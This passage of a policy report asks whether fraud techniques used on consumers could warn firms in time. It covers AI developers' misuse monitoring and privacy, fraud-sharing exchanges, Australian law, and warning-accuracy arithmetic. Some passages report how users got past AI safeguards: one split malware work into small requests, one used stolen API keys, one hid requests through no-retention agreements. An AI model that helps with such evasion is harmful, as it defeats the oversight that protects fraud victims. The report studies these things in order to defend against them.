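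Refusing a request may not stop an operation either. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user came back for help editing status reports, from which OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead. A gang that used only a local model would not give a developer this evidence.

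This gap matters more for fake faces than for text. DeepFaceLive runs on the user's computer, so a chatbot developer would not see the face swap, but it might see a question about how to install the program.

When an operation uses models from several companies, each company sees only part of it. Besides Claude, the Chinese dating apps used a smaller model from another company to suggest replies for staff, and an image model to edit the pictures. If a gang wrote its family scams with one chatbot and its company scams with another, neither developer would see that the gang had changed targets.

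Users also hide their purpose. The instructions behind the dating apps read like those of an ordinary companion service, and no single conversation revealed the deception. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware, but its safeguards were less effective when he split the work into small pieces. Criminals can also use someone else's account. One group stole an AI access key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so its requests would have seemed to come from the key's owner.

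Short data retention makes it harder to compare behaviour over time. Some customers have agreements under which the developer does not keep their conversations. The platform whose operator returned within days had used such an arrangement to hide its users' requests. A developer that does keep conversations may delete them before a gang changes target. Scattered Canary took about seven years to move from targeting individuals to targeting companies. A developer that deleted conversations after two years would have had nothing to compare, unless it had kept a short description of the original scam.

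### The privacy objection

This monitoring requires a company to analyse conversations that its users may consider private. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers, and very few of them are criminals. Clio has four protections for ordinary analysis. A model leaves out private details when it describes each conversation, and again when it summarises each cluster. The system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.

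An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in Clio's final clusters. But the protections come with no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from Clio's results. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that several protections could fail together, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying anyone in it.

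They reply that testing a model before release cannot predict every misuse, and that companies in many industries already use similar methods to group data. They also point to regular privacy audits, strict limits on who can see the results, and a design that does not support analysis by location. They argue that publishing the method encourages other companies to be open about theirs.

This defence is more convincing for publishing counts than for investigating accounts. A developer could publish monthly totals of questions about fake relatives and fake executives without identifying anyone. To show that one gang had moved from targeting families to targeting firms, it would have to follow particular accounts, and Anthropic switches off two of Clio's four protections for that kind of work. Mistakes in that work would affect real customers. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged people who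 wanted help with their CVs, possibly because CVs contain so much personal information. An accountant who asks a chatbot to draft an urgent payment request could easily be flagged too.

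## What can platforms, banks and police see, and who do they tell?

The companies that carry a scammer's messages and the victim's money hold evidence that AI developers lack. Maxwell (2026), in *FFIS Research*, summarises a survey of platforms for sharing fraud information, carried out by a programme at RUSI, a British think tank. He places social media and telephone companies at the start of a fraud, when criminals make contact, and banks at the end, when the money leaves. Together with the police, these companies can see most steps of a consumer scam. But they usually pass on only a phone number, web link or account to block, and seldom describe the technique, which a finance director would need to know.

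### Who sees which part

Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026) describes how Lisa matched with "Justin" on a dating platform. He moved the conversation to WhatsApp and, weeks later, asked for US$500 to recover his passport and another US$2,000 for a plane ticket. The dating platform could have recorded his profile and first messages, but not the request for money. WhatsApp could not routinely read that request either, because its messages are encrypted. Lisa's bank had no payment to record, because a friend became suspicious and Lisa never paid.

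Dating and social media platforms get the earliest evidence, but a false profile does not show which scam will follow. Messaging services depend heavily on users to report what they receive. These services can still supply useful leads, as WhatsApp did when it alerted OpenAI to the Poipet network.

More of the crime takes place on marketplaces' own systems, which hold the listings, payments, refund claims and photos. A marketplace can compare one buyer's claims against hundreds of sellers, which no single seller can do. It may still ignore what a seller has noticed, as the Chinese platform did when it refunded the buyer of the cut-up garment. It also can't see what buyers and sellers do once they agree to deal elsewhere.

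Banks learn of most scams after the money has gone. Australian banks report scams through the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange, and 98.4% of its 202,943 reports for 2025 involved a loss. At Scamwatch, the country's public reporting service, the share was 14.1%. A bank knows the accounts, amount and time of a payment but not what the scammer said on the phone, so a transfer to someone posing as a son can look the same as one to someone posing as a lover.

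Commonwealth Bank of Australia hears some of these calls through thousands of AI chatbots that talk to scammers. It feeds information from these conversations into its scam detection almost immediately. This is one of the few ways to record a new scam story before a real customer hears it. The bank could also have some chatbots pose as payroll clerks to find out whether the same gangs try their methods on companies.

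Telephone companies can act while a campaign is under way because they see phone numbers, routes and traffic volumes. Australian companies reported blocking 492.7 million scam calls and 153.5 million scam texts in 2025. Telephone companies do not normally listen to conversations, so they see little sign of a gang that rings one family at a time from an ordinary number, whether or not the voice is cloned. They are better placed to spot new methods of SIM swapping, because it targets their own staff.

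National reporting centres receive victims' accounts of scams. About 86% of Scamwatch's 200,675 reports in 2025 came from people who had lost nothing, and the National Anti-Scam Centre values these reports because they explain how scams work. But people can report only the scams they recognise, and many do not report even those. Preliminary survey results cited in PPC Land's *91% of anti-fraud leaders want data sharing* suggest that 71% of people who experienced a scam did not try to report it.

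Researchers who read criminal forums may learn of a method before anyone has used it, but academic studies come out late. The study of forum members' views on AI appeared the year after the posts it covered. Security companies that monitor the same forums are presumably faster, but they sell what they find to their customers.

### Operation Level Up

The FBI tries to reach some victims before they complain. In January 2024 it started Operation Level Up with the US Secret Service to identify people losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud and contact them. By February 2025 agents had alerted more than 4,300 US victims and saved them more than $285 million, according to Butler Eagle's *FBI reports progress cracking down on crypto scams on Thursday*. About 76% of the people they contacted did not know they were being scammed.

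Orrick (2025) reports that 6,475 victims had been notified by the end of June 2025. The IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* gives a total of almost 9,000 by April 2026, with estimated savings of $562 million. That is about $62,000 per person, but nobody can observe what they would have lost without the call. If the estimate includes the quarter or so who already knew they were being scammed, and they would have stopped paying anyway, the savings fall to about $427 million. Even the full estimate, which covers more than two years, is small beside the $8 billion that investment fraud cost in 2025.

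The operation is still the best evidence that investigators can find victims without waiting for complaints. It gives companies no warning, because agents contact only individuals already affected by a known type of fraud.

### Following one technique towards an accounts department

Suppose a gang starts ringing Australian parents using a copy of their child's voice, and a second caller posing as a lawyer asks for a bank transfer. One mother pays. Her bank tries to recall the money and can alert the bank that received it. If she reports the call to Scamwatch, the National Anti-Scam Centre can give the caller's number to phone companies, as it did with 4,246 numbers in 2025.

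Her description of the copied voice and the fake lawyer either isn't passed to those companies with the number or helps them little. It becomes useful when an analyst notices that several parents have told the same story. That could take a while, because reporting centres usually sort scams by the pretext or the way the money is lost. In the National Anti-Scam Centre's combined figures, A$872 million, or 40% of losses, came under "other", which covers everything outside the five costliest types. Losses from cloned-voice calls could be in that category, among the investment scams, or both.

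If the analysts spot the pattern, the obvious next step is a public warning to families. A finance director who saw it on the news might think of her own children. She would see that it applied to her firm only if a bank, a trade body or the police rewrote it for businesses, as the FBI did for SIM swaps in 2019.

A help desk has a slightly better chance of hearing about these calls, because it usually works with IT security staff who may subscribe to alerts. But those staff mostly look for malicious links and software, and have little reason to read about calls to parents. Somebody has to recognise that resetting a password because the caller's voice is familiar is the same mistake the mother made.

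So the signal reaches the reporting centre but not most companies. The mule's account number may reach a company's bank, which might then block a payment to it, but only if the gang uses the same account again.

### What the exchanges share

Several schemes already pass fraud information between companies, and most of them help members to block something quickly.

| Scheme | What members share | Status in 2026 |
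|---|---|---|
| Global Signal Exchange | Web links, domains, IP and email addresses | 1.2 billion signals by June |
| Meta's Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange | Fraud signals from Meta, banks, retailers and telephone companies | Running since 2024 |
| Meta's ThreatExchange | Text, links, and digital fingerprints of images and videos | Running, mostly through invitation-only groups |
| Salv Bridge | Personal data on suspects | Over 100 financial institutions in the EU and UK |
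| UK Online Crime Centre | Data on scam websites, texts, accounts and profiles | In development, after a pilot |
| Scams Prevention Framework, Australia | Information that helps to disrupt a scam | Law passed, sharing duty not yet in force |

The Global Signal Exchange is a UK non-profit that Google co-founded. It began with web links and IP addresses, according to *The Global Signal Exchange*, a page from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA). Its size is a poor guide to how many techniques it covers, because a gang that sets up a thousand websites for one scam adds a thousand signals but no new technique.

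New Business' *How 87 email addresses became 50,000 disruptions* (2026) describes the exchange's best-known result. The UK's National Crime Agency supplied 87 email addresses and four web links. Google's staff used them to find a cluster of Gmail accounts linked to a criminal network, which led to action against nearly 50,000 accounts and more than 5,000 fake websites. The exercise uncovered much more of one network, but nobody outside the exchange would have learned from it how that network deceived people.

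Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* surveyed 12 private-sector data-sharing exchanges in the US. It lists seven types of data they hold: domains and IP addresses, phone numbers, financial account numbers, transaction details, email addresses, cryptocurrency addresses and identity checks. These help a company recognise a particular offender or payment, but not a new way of deceiving people. Some exchanges also give members reports on current scam trends, which could describe a technique, but only four of the 12 exchanges work across industries.

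Meta's *Get Started with ThreatExchange* lists more flexible types of data that members can share, including passages of text and search patterns, so a scam script could in principle pass from one company to another. A bank could then search its staff's messages for phrases that a dating platform had found. Phone calls are harder to match this way, because software can produce a new recording for every victim.

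Salv, which sells one of the platforms in the RUSI survey, says the 37 platforms range from those that share anonymised descriptions of fraud to those that share personal data on suspects. It also reports that criminals ejected by one bank try to join another after a median of nine days. The second bank therefore needs a criminal's name within days to stop him. A description of his method can arrive later and still be useful, because it also helps against gangs that neither bank has encountered.

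Salv says that about half of the cases reported through the platform it sells lead to the recovery of at least some money. It also says that one large Nordic bank raised its recovery rate from 10% to 80% after adopting the platform. Both figures measure how well banks recover money that has already been transferred.

### Do new techniques reach other kinds of target?

Analysing data in the Global Signal Exchange can reveal when scammers use the same methods on different groups. According to PPC Land, OXIL, the company that owns the exchange, studied nearly 30 million signals and found that scammers used overlapping tactics and the same kinds of websites on adults with gambling addictions and on adolescents. Both groups are private individuals, but researchers could compare websites aimed at consumers with websites aimed at company staff in the same way. This would work for fake login pages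 and fake investment firms, but not for voice calls.

Australia's "fusion cells", temporary taskforces that each focus on one type of scam, come closer to sharing techniques. According to the National Anti-Scam Centre, the Romance Scam Fusion Cell ran from July to December 2025 and included dating and social media platforms, banks, police, cryptocurrency exchanges and survivors. It referred 1,004 suspicious transactions and 168 cryptocurrency wallets for investigation or blocking. It also wrote guides for bank staff, police and support workers on how to recognise a romance scam. The guides describe how offenders behave, which could help employers too, but they are meant to protect individuals. The final report came out in March 2026, three months after the taskforce ended.

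The earlier Job Scam Fusion Cell was more useful to employers, since fake recruiters use the names and procedures of real companies. Its main published results were the removal of more than 29,000 social media accounts and 1,850 fake job advertisements, and the disruption of more than 800 cryptocurrency wallets. The National Anti-Scam Centre has since started a fusion cell on fake gambling platforms, which its *Join the fight* calls an emerging scam. That suggests the centre can organise around a new type of fraud, but the victims are again consumers.

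In the UK, the National Crime Agency's economic crime centre worked with banks and produced more than 100 intelligence reports for the police over the past year, according to its *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026*. Banks reviewed and strengthened their controls as a result. The new Online Crime Centre has more than £30 million, but RegTech Analyst's *New UK fraud strategy targets global scam networks* describes its job as shutting websites, blocking texts, freezing accounts and removing profiles.

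In none of these results did a new technique seen in consumer fraud lead companies in another industry to change their defences. Consumer fraud is most likely to prompt such a change at banks, because they see frauds on their customers and are also targets themselves. A bank's fraud team that hears about cloned voices from customers can warn the colleagues who approve the bank's own payments without any information-sharing between companies, whereas an engineering firm has no such team.

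### Centres for each industry, and for AI

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which companies in an industry set up to share information about threats, are the schemes most likely to send organisations descriptions of attack techniques. At FS-ISAC, the financial industry's centre, analysts investigate members' alerts and add context. A centre like this can explain how an attack works, but its members have most reason to report attacks on themselves.

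The US government proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI in July 2025. In February 2026, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described an "ongoing policy dialogue" about it and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centres. A separate body called AI-ISAC launched in October 2025, according to its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches* (2025).

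The US government has since turned to other groups. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a July plan for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information about software vulnerabilities. By November there was also a White House AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' fears that leaving out CISA would make it harder to work with those providers. Neither group is designed for techniques like voice cloning, which don't exploit software flaws.

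Maxwell found that no AI developer belonged to any of the anti-fraud platforms in the RUSI survey. If a developer noticed scam scripts shifting from family emergencies to finance directors, it would have to contact banks one by one or publish a report.

### Australia's Scams Prevention Framework

Australia is trying to make sharing compulsory. Its parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025, and in May 2026 the government designated banks, telephone companies and key digital platforms as the first industries covered (Australian Treasury, 2026). Most duties start on 31 March 2027, according to the *Scams Prevention Framework* page from ASIC, one of the regulators.

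Companies will have to report "actionable scam intelligence", or information relevant to disrupting a suspected scam. The competition regulator can then pass it to other affected companies. But this duty has no effect until the government makes rules about what to report and how. The Australian Treasury expects these rules to apply by the end of 2027, according to its *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026). What counts as actionable will largely determine whether the scheme shares scammers' techniques or only more phone numbers.

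The draft rules cover a digital platform only if it has at least 200,000 monthly users in Australia and belongs to a group with global revenue above A$1 billion. A small dating app would therefore have no duty to report, even if a new scam appeared there first.

The framework protects individuals and small businesses with fewer than 100 employees and an annual turnover below A$10 million, according to Dundas Lawyers. It is unusual in covering consumers and some organisations under the same rules. The framework would still apply if a technique moved from families to corner shops, but not if it moved to a hospital or a large engineering firm. In a joint submission published by Consumer Action (2026), consumer groups warn that the framework is on course to be weak, in which case scam losses would keep rising.

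### Why companies hold back

Many companies hesitate to join exchanges because of legal and regulatory concerns. One concern is that an honest trader may sue if a shared signal causes a platform to remove their website, and it is unclear who should be liable. The Aspen Institute also heard that some paying members neither contribute data nor answer requests.

In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits over sharing information about cyber threats. It expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The Act covers "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures, so it may not cover information about a phone call made in a cloned voice.

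The usual responses to the liability problem are contracts and better data. Exchanges make members sign confidentiality agreements and follow strict data-handling rules, and the Global Signal Exchange lets users report false positives. Australia also penalises companies for doing too little, with fines of up to A$50 million per breach (Gilbert + Tobin, 2026). But heavy penalties could encourage companies to report everything, making a new technique hard to spot among millions of routine reports.

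Competition law is a concern because many members of an information-sharing exchange are rivals, and they might agree to block a competitor's service in the name of preventing fraud. Sharing a description of a scam carries less risk, because it need not mention prices, customers or whom to refuse. A former US council for operators of essential services gave them legal protection for joint discussions, but its replacement does not, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

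Data protection law restricts the sharing of names, accounts and phone numbers, especially across borders. Maxwell reports that uncertainty about what the law allows is one of the main obstacles to sharing. With the right arrangements, personal data can be shared across borders, as Salv Bridge and a Nordic banking hub already do. The law is less of an obstacle to early warnings, because they can describe a method without including personal data. For example, a reporting centre could send every company in the country the warning "Callers copy a relative's voice and then introduce a lawyer".

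Inconsistent fraud categories may be the harder problem for such a warning. Maxwell notes that countries classify frauds differently and recommends learning from cybersecurity, where specialists have developed a common vocabulary for threats. GASA's *Federal Reserve’s ScamClassifier Model* covers the US Federal Reserve's scheme for classifying scams. But a common list of scam types would not reveal a technique that criminals use in several of them. Reporting forms would also need a question about technique, such as whether the caller imitated someone the victim knew. The question would need the same wording whether the person reporting was a parent or an accountant.

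## Would a warning come in time, and how often would it be wrong?

Even if the exchanges shared techniques as readily as phone numbers, warnings would help a finance director only if they arrived before the attack and were right often enough to act on. Nobody seems to have measured either for AI-enabled fraud, but researchers have timed phishing attacks and tested early warnings of software attacks and influenza.

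### What is left of the lead time

Usable lead time can be written as a formula, in which the gap is the full lead time:

usable lead time = gap − (detecting + confirming + sharing + responding).

Suppose a technique appears on consumer platforms 10 months before it is used against organisations. Analysts take 3 months to notice it and 1 month to confirm it. The warning takes 1 month to reach firms, and they take 4 months to change their checks, which leaves 1 month to spare.

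All of these figures are invented, and small changes to them matter. If the gap were 8 months, firms would finish preparing a month after the first attack. Gaps also vary, so the average can be misleading. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 20 months, the average would still be 10, but defenders who needed 9 months would be too late for 45% of techniques.

A late warning can still help, because criminals reach most firms well after the first victim. But once the first company case is public, it probably warns other firms better than any consumer case could, so consumer cases are most useful as a warning before then.

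Researchers have measured how quickly phishing, in which fake websites collect people's passwords, is detected. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tracked 4.8 million victims over a year using the records of a large financial company that criminals often impersonate. Victims appeared in these records because many fake sites load images from the real company's servers. The average campaign lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last. Anti-phishing services took nine hours to detect it, and browser warnings peaked seven hours later, about five hours before the last victim. Almost 38% of victims' visits came after detection.

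That study covered one company's customers. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tracked 286,237 phishing addresses over five months, checking each one every half hour from when someone reported it to an industry database. Half of the sites went offline within about five and a half hours, though a minority of long-lived ones raised the average to 54 hours. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist behind the warnings in several browsers, caught only 18.4% of the sites and took 4.5 days on average, by which time 84% of sites had gone offline.

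These defenders already knew what a phishing page looks like, and each alert concerned one website. A technique such as phoning people with a cloned voice outlasts thousands of websites, so a warning about it stays useful for longer. But the technique also takes longer to detect, because someone has to notice that different victims are describing the same thing.

Evidence on the other steps comes mostly from single cases.

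| Step | Invented delay | A real delay |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 3 months | 9 hours for an average phishing campaign |
| Confirming | 1 month | 3 months from the first police account of the Arup fraud to the company's confirmation of fake voices and images |
| Sharing | 1 month | 3 months from the end of Australia's romance scam taskforce to its final report |
| Responding | 4 months | About 4 years after the FBI's 2019 warning about SIM swaps, many organisations still used text-message codes |

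If confirming and sharing each took three months, the example would go from having one month to spare to being three months short. If firms took four years to respond, the gap would have to be several years long. A few of the historical gaps were that long, but the first known company victims of cloned voices had no warning from consumer cases.

The time needed to respond depends heavily on the measure. A firm can tell its staff within a week to ring back on a known number before paying, which would leave almost five months to spare in the example. But it could also do this now, without waiting for a warning. Warnings matter more for measures that are too expensive or disruptive to adopt just in case.

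### Is AI shortening the gap?

Dates of first use are too uncertain to show whether AI is shortening the time between attacks on consumers and attacks on organisations. It is easier to measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Once an open-weight model can do something, any criminal can use it unobserved, which makes it more likely that consumers and organisations will be targeted at around the same time.

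In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this lag for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model four months older. On the 32-step attack it matched a closed model almost seven months older. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in hacking, but about six months behind in general ability.

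Other estimates differ. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives several dated estimates of its own. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found a longer lag on those with secret questions, which developers cannot train their models to answer.

| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
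| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Various, public questions | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Various, secret questions | 8 to 10 |

AISI's figures show the lag in hacking ability shrinking, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general lag widened slightly. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, the next strong open-weight model, was still significantly below the newest closed models. The lag is therefore not clearly closing, but most estimates of it are shorter than the nine months that defenders need in the example.

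AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, but warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its tests. A criminal can clone voices with a far less capable model than the best one for hacking, so the relevant date for voice cloning is when cheap software for it appeared, which was years ago.

AI can also exploit defenders' delays. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. A public warning that describes a fraud method in detail has a similar weakness, because criminals can read it while firms are still rewriting their rules.

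Defenders use AI too. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware crew changes tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. This objection applies strongly to payment fraud. AI might help detect and confirm a technique sooner, since software can compare thousands of victims' reports in hours. But it does much less to shorten the longest delay in the example, which is the time a firm takes to agree new approval rules and train its staff.

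### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose attackers use 40 new techniques against consumers in a year and later use 4 of them against organisations. Suppose also that a warning system catches 75% of those 4 and wrongly flags 20% of the other 36.

| | Reach organisations | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 7.2 | 10.2 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 28.8 | 29.8 |
| Total | 4 | 36 | 40 |

The system's precision, the share of its alarms that turn out to be right, is 3 out of 10.2, or about 29%. Flagging every technique would be right 10% of the time. About seven of the system's alarms in ten are still false, because techniques that never reach organisations are nine times as common as those that do.

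In general, if b is the share of techniques that reach organisations, s the share of those that the system catches and f the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then

precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

Catching all four techniques would raise precision only to 36%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 20% to 5% instead would raise it to 63%. If only one technique in 40 reached organisations, precision would drop to 9%, even if the system's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same.

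A correct alarm can also come too late. If defenders were in time for only 55% of techniques, as in the example with varying gaps, between one and two of the ten alarms each year would be correct and early enough. A system that monitors only consumer platforms would also miss every technique that is used against organisations first.

### When a doubtful alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the response is cheap and the loss would be large. Acting pays on average when

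chance of an attack > cost of the measure / loss it would prevent.

If a measure costs $20,000 and would prevent a loss of $500,000, the threshold is 4%. If it stops only half of attacks, it prevents an average loss of $250,000 per attack, and the threshold rises to 8%.

The 29% precision is the chance that the technique will reach some organisation, not that it will hit a particular firm. It is far above both thresholds, but a firm can't compare it with them directly. If one firm in 20 is successfully attacked whenever a technique reaches organisations, a firm that hears an alarm has a 1.5% chance of being hit, which is too low to justify spending $20,000. The spending would pay only if about 14% of firms were hit.

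The threshold falls to 0.2% if the firm spends only $1,000 on telling accounts staff about the technique and checking that they follow the call-back rule. That would be worth the money even if the technique hit only one firm in 150. Firms could therefore respond to a weak alarm with a short briefing and keep costly changes for techniques that have already reached other firms. They can also respond to several alarms with one measure, since calling back on a known number works against a cloned voice, a face swap and a forged email.

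The rule works on averages, so a small firm that a $500,000 loss would bankrupt has reason to spend more than the amount it gives. It also leaves out the effect of false alarms on staff, who may stop listening to the briefings if seven in ten concern frauds that never arrive.

### Predicting software attacks from Twitter

Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras (2015), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, built a system to solve a very similar problem. Researchers and companies announce thousands of software flaws a year, and technicians cannot fix them all at once, but criminals exploit only a few. The team collected 287,717 tweets from February 2014 to January 2015 that mentioned a flaw by its official number. Of the 5,865 flaws announced in that time, they found evidence of real attacks on 77, or 1.3%.

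The researchers trained a standard classifier on 67 features, including the words in the tweets, the accounts that posted them, and each flaw's official severity score. At the setting they chose, 45% of its alarms were right, about 35 times the rate expected from picking flaws at random. With the severity score alone, under 9% of alarms were right at every setting.

The first tweet about an exploited flaw typically appeared 10 days before an antivirus company's records showed the attack, but it rarely contained enough information to justify an alarm. Waiting for confirmation took up most of that time, and the median lead was two days by the time the classifier reached 45% precision. In about 20% of cases, the first tweet came after the antivirus company had responded, so no early alarm was possible. Attacks may also have begun before the company recorded them, so the true lead could be shorter.

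Accepting more false alarms gained little time on average but sometimes helped. The classifier flagged Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, three hours after the first tweet about it. When it was set so that about 25% of its warnings were correct, it took 10 minutes. Two days, or even three hours, can be enough to install an urgent software update, but not to change how a company approves payments.

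Anyone can post on Twitter, so the researchers also simulated attackers who try to mislead the system. More than 300,000 fake tweets from convincing accounts cut precision to about 20%. Crude fake accounts cost only $17 per thousand, but the random noise they posted did much less damage. Attackers could mislead a public scam-reporting service in the same way. One defence would be to give more weight to sources with a good record, since restricting the classifier to the most informative 20% of users did not reduce its precision.

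The 45% figure may be too low, because the antivirus company had no product for Linux, so the researchers probably counted some correct alarms about Linux flaws as false. It may also be too high, because they mostly mixed earlier and later flaws in the training and test data, which lets a classifier learn from events later than those it has to predict. *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-Source Data*, which repeated key parts of earlier studies of this kind, found that such choices had inflated those studies' results. A test of fraud warnings should therefore use only information that was available on the day of each alarm.

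### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began to estimate US flu levels from people's searches. It compared 50 million common search terms with official figures on doctor visits and combined the 45 terms that matched best. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, its estimates came out one to two weeks before the official ones. *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, says that Google's system was at first reported to be 97% accurate.

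Google Flu Trends then missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. That September, Google introduced an updated model that used data from the start of the pandemic (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*). In the winter of 2012–13, the system put the peak three weeks late and at one point predicted more than double the official share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

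*The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) gives two main reasons for Google Flu Trends' errors. Google had 50 million search terms but only 1,152 official figures to match them against, so many terms matched by chance. Its engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which rise in winter just as flu does. The system failed when flu came out of season in 2009 because it was partly detecting winter rather than flu. Google also kept changing its search engine. By 2012 it was suggesting extra searches and possible diagnoses, which probably increased flu searches without any increase in flu.

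*Social media* puts more weight on news coverage, which led healthy people to search for flu. *The Parable of Google Flu* argues that this is less likely to be the main cause, because the estimates were too high for 100 of 108 weeks and the system had coped with earlier flu scares. An AI developer that counted how many people asked its chatbot about fake executives would face both problems. The count would rise after news stories and change whenever the developer changed the chatbot. The developer would also have far fewer events to learn from than Google had, with perhaps four techniques a year reaching organisations.

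Official figures that were three weeks old predicted current flu levels better than Google's flu-tracking system did, and combining the two sources worked better than using either alone. The equivalent simple baseline for fraud would be a forecast that ignores consumer cases and issues an alarm whenever a powerful new tool comes out. If consumer reports can't improve on that forecast, organisations don't need to watch them.

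### Why a good warning can look like a false alarm

A warning about fraud can change the fraud it predicts. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* (2020) calls this effect forecast feedback, and *Performative paternalism* (2025) discusses it for COVID-19. For example, if a model predicts that hospitals will run out of critical care beds, people may stay at home and prevent the shortage. The prediction would have been useful, but it would look wrong to anyone who compared it with the number of patients.

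In the example with 40 techniques, suppose that two of the three correct alarms persuade firms to check payments so carefully that criminals give up on those techniques. Only one alarm in about ten would then appear correct, the same 10% that someone would get by flagging every technique. The system would look worthless because two of its warnings had prevented the misuse they predicted.

The same argument can excuse a bad system, because its operators can claim that every false alarm was an attack they prevented. They can test that claim only if they decide beforehand what would count as evidence of prevention. Failed attempts are better evidence than losses, since a criminal who phones an accountant in a cloned voice and gets nothing has still used the technique. Outcomes at firms that never received the warning are better still, because they show what would have happened without it.

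### A trial with dated predictions

A prospective trial would make predictions before anyone knew the outcome. Each month, a panel of analysts would list new techniques used against consumers, applying a fixed definition. For each, they would publish a probability that criminals would use it against an organisation within two years. They would also state what evidence would settle the question, such as a recorded call or a police finding.

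Publishing a detailed prediction might give criminals ideas. The panel could instead publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code calculated from the text. Nobody can work out the text from a good hash, but once the panel releases the prediction, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the wording has not changed. The panel would keep only the prediction secret, and could still warn firms privately.

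People who did not make the predictions would judge the outcomes without seeing the probabilities. A common way to score the results is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

over all predictions, where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the example, a panel that gave every technique a 10% chance would score 0.09. One that gave 29% to the flagged techniques and 3% to the rest would score about 0.077, if those probabilities were accurate. The improvement is real but small, so the trial would need to run for some time. Three right alarms out of 10 would happen by luck about 7% of the time if the panel had no skill, and six out of 20 only about 1% of the time.

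Scoring two years of alarms, each followed for two years, would take four years. By then the AI tools, and perhaps the panel's methods, would be very different. A shorter limit would give quicker answers but count every technique that migrated slowly to organisations as a false alarm, so the panel could score each prediction after six months, one year and two years. It should also record techniques that criminals used on organisations first, because a system that missed all of them could still score very well on the alarms it raised.

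To test whether warnings help, as well as whether they are right, the trial could send specific alerts to a random half of the volunteer firms at once and to the rest three months later. The organisers could then see whether the predicted attacks reached the firms still waiting. This would partly solve the problem that a warning can look like a false alarm because it prevented the attack. Delaying an alert could expose firms to harm, so all of them should get standard advice from the start, and the organisers should send any delayed alert to everyone as soon as a firm reports a serious attack.

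Real attacks on any one firm are rare, so a trial that measured actual losses would need many volunteers. If 2% of firms without an alert lost money and alerts halved that, each group would need about 2,300 firms for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial using simulated attacks would need far fewer. With employers' agreement, the organisers could ring accounts staff in a cloned voice and record who started a payment without checking. If alerts cut the failure rate from 30% to 20%, about 290 firms in each group would be enough.

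The trial should also log when each technique first left a trace of its use against consumers, when an analyst noticed it, when someone confirmed it, when firms received the warning, when they changed their checks, and when criminals first tried the technique on an organisation.
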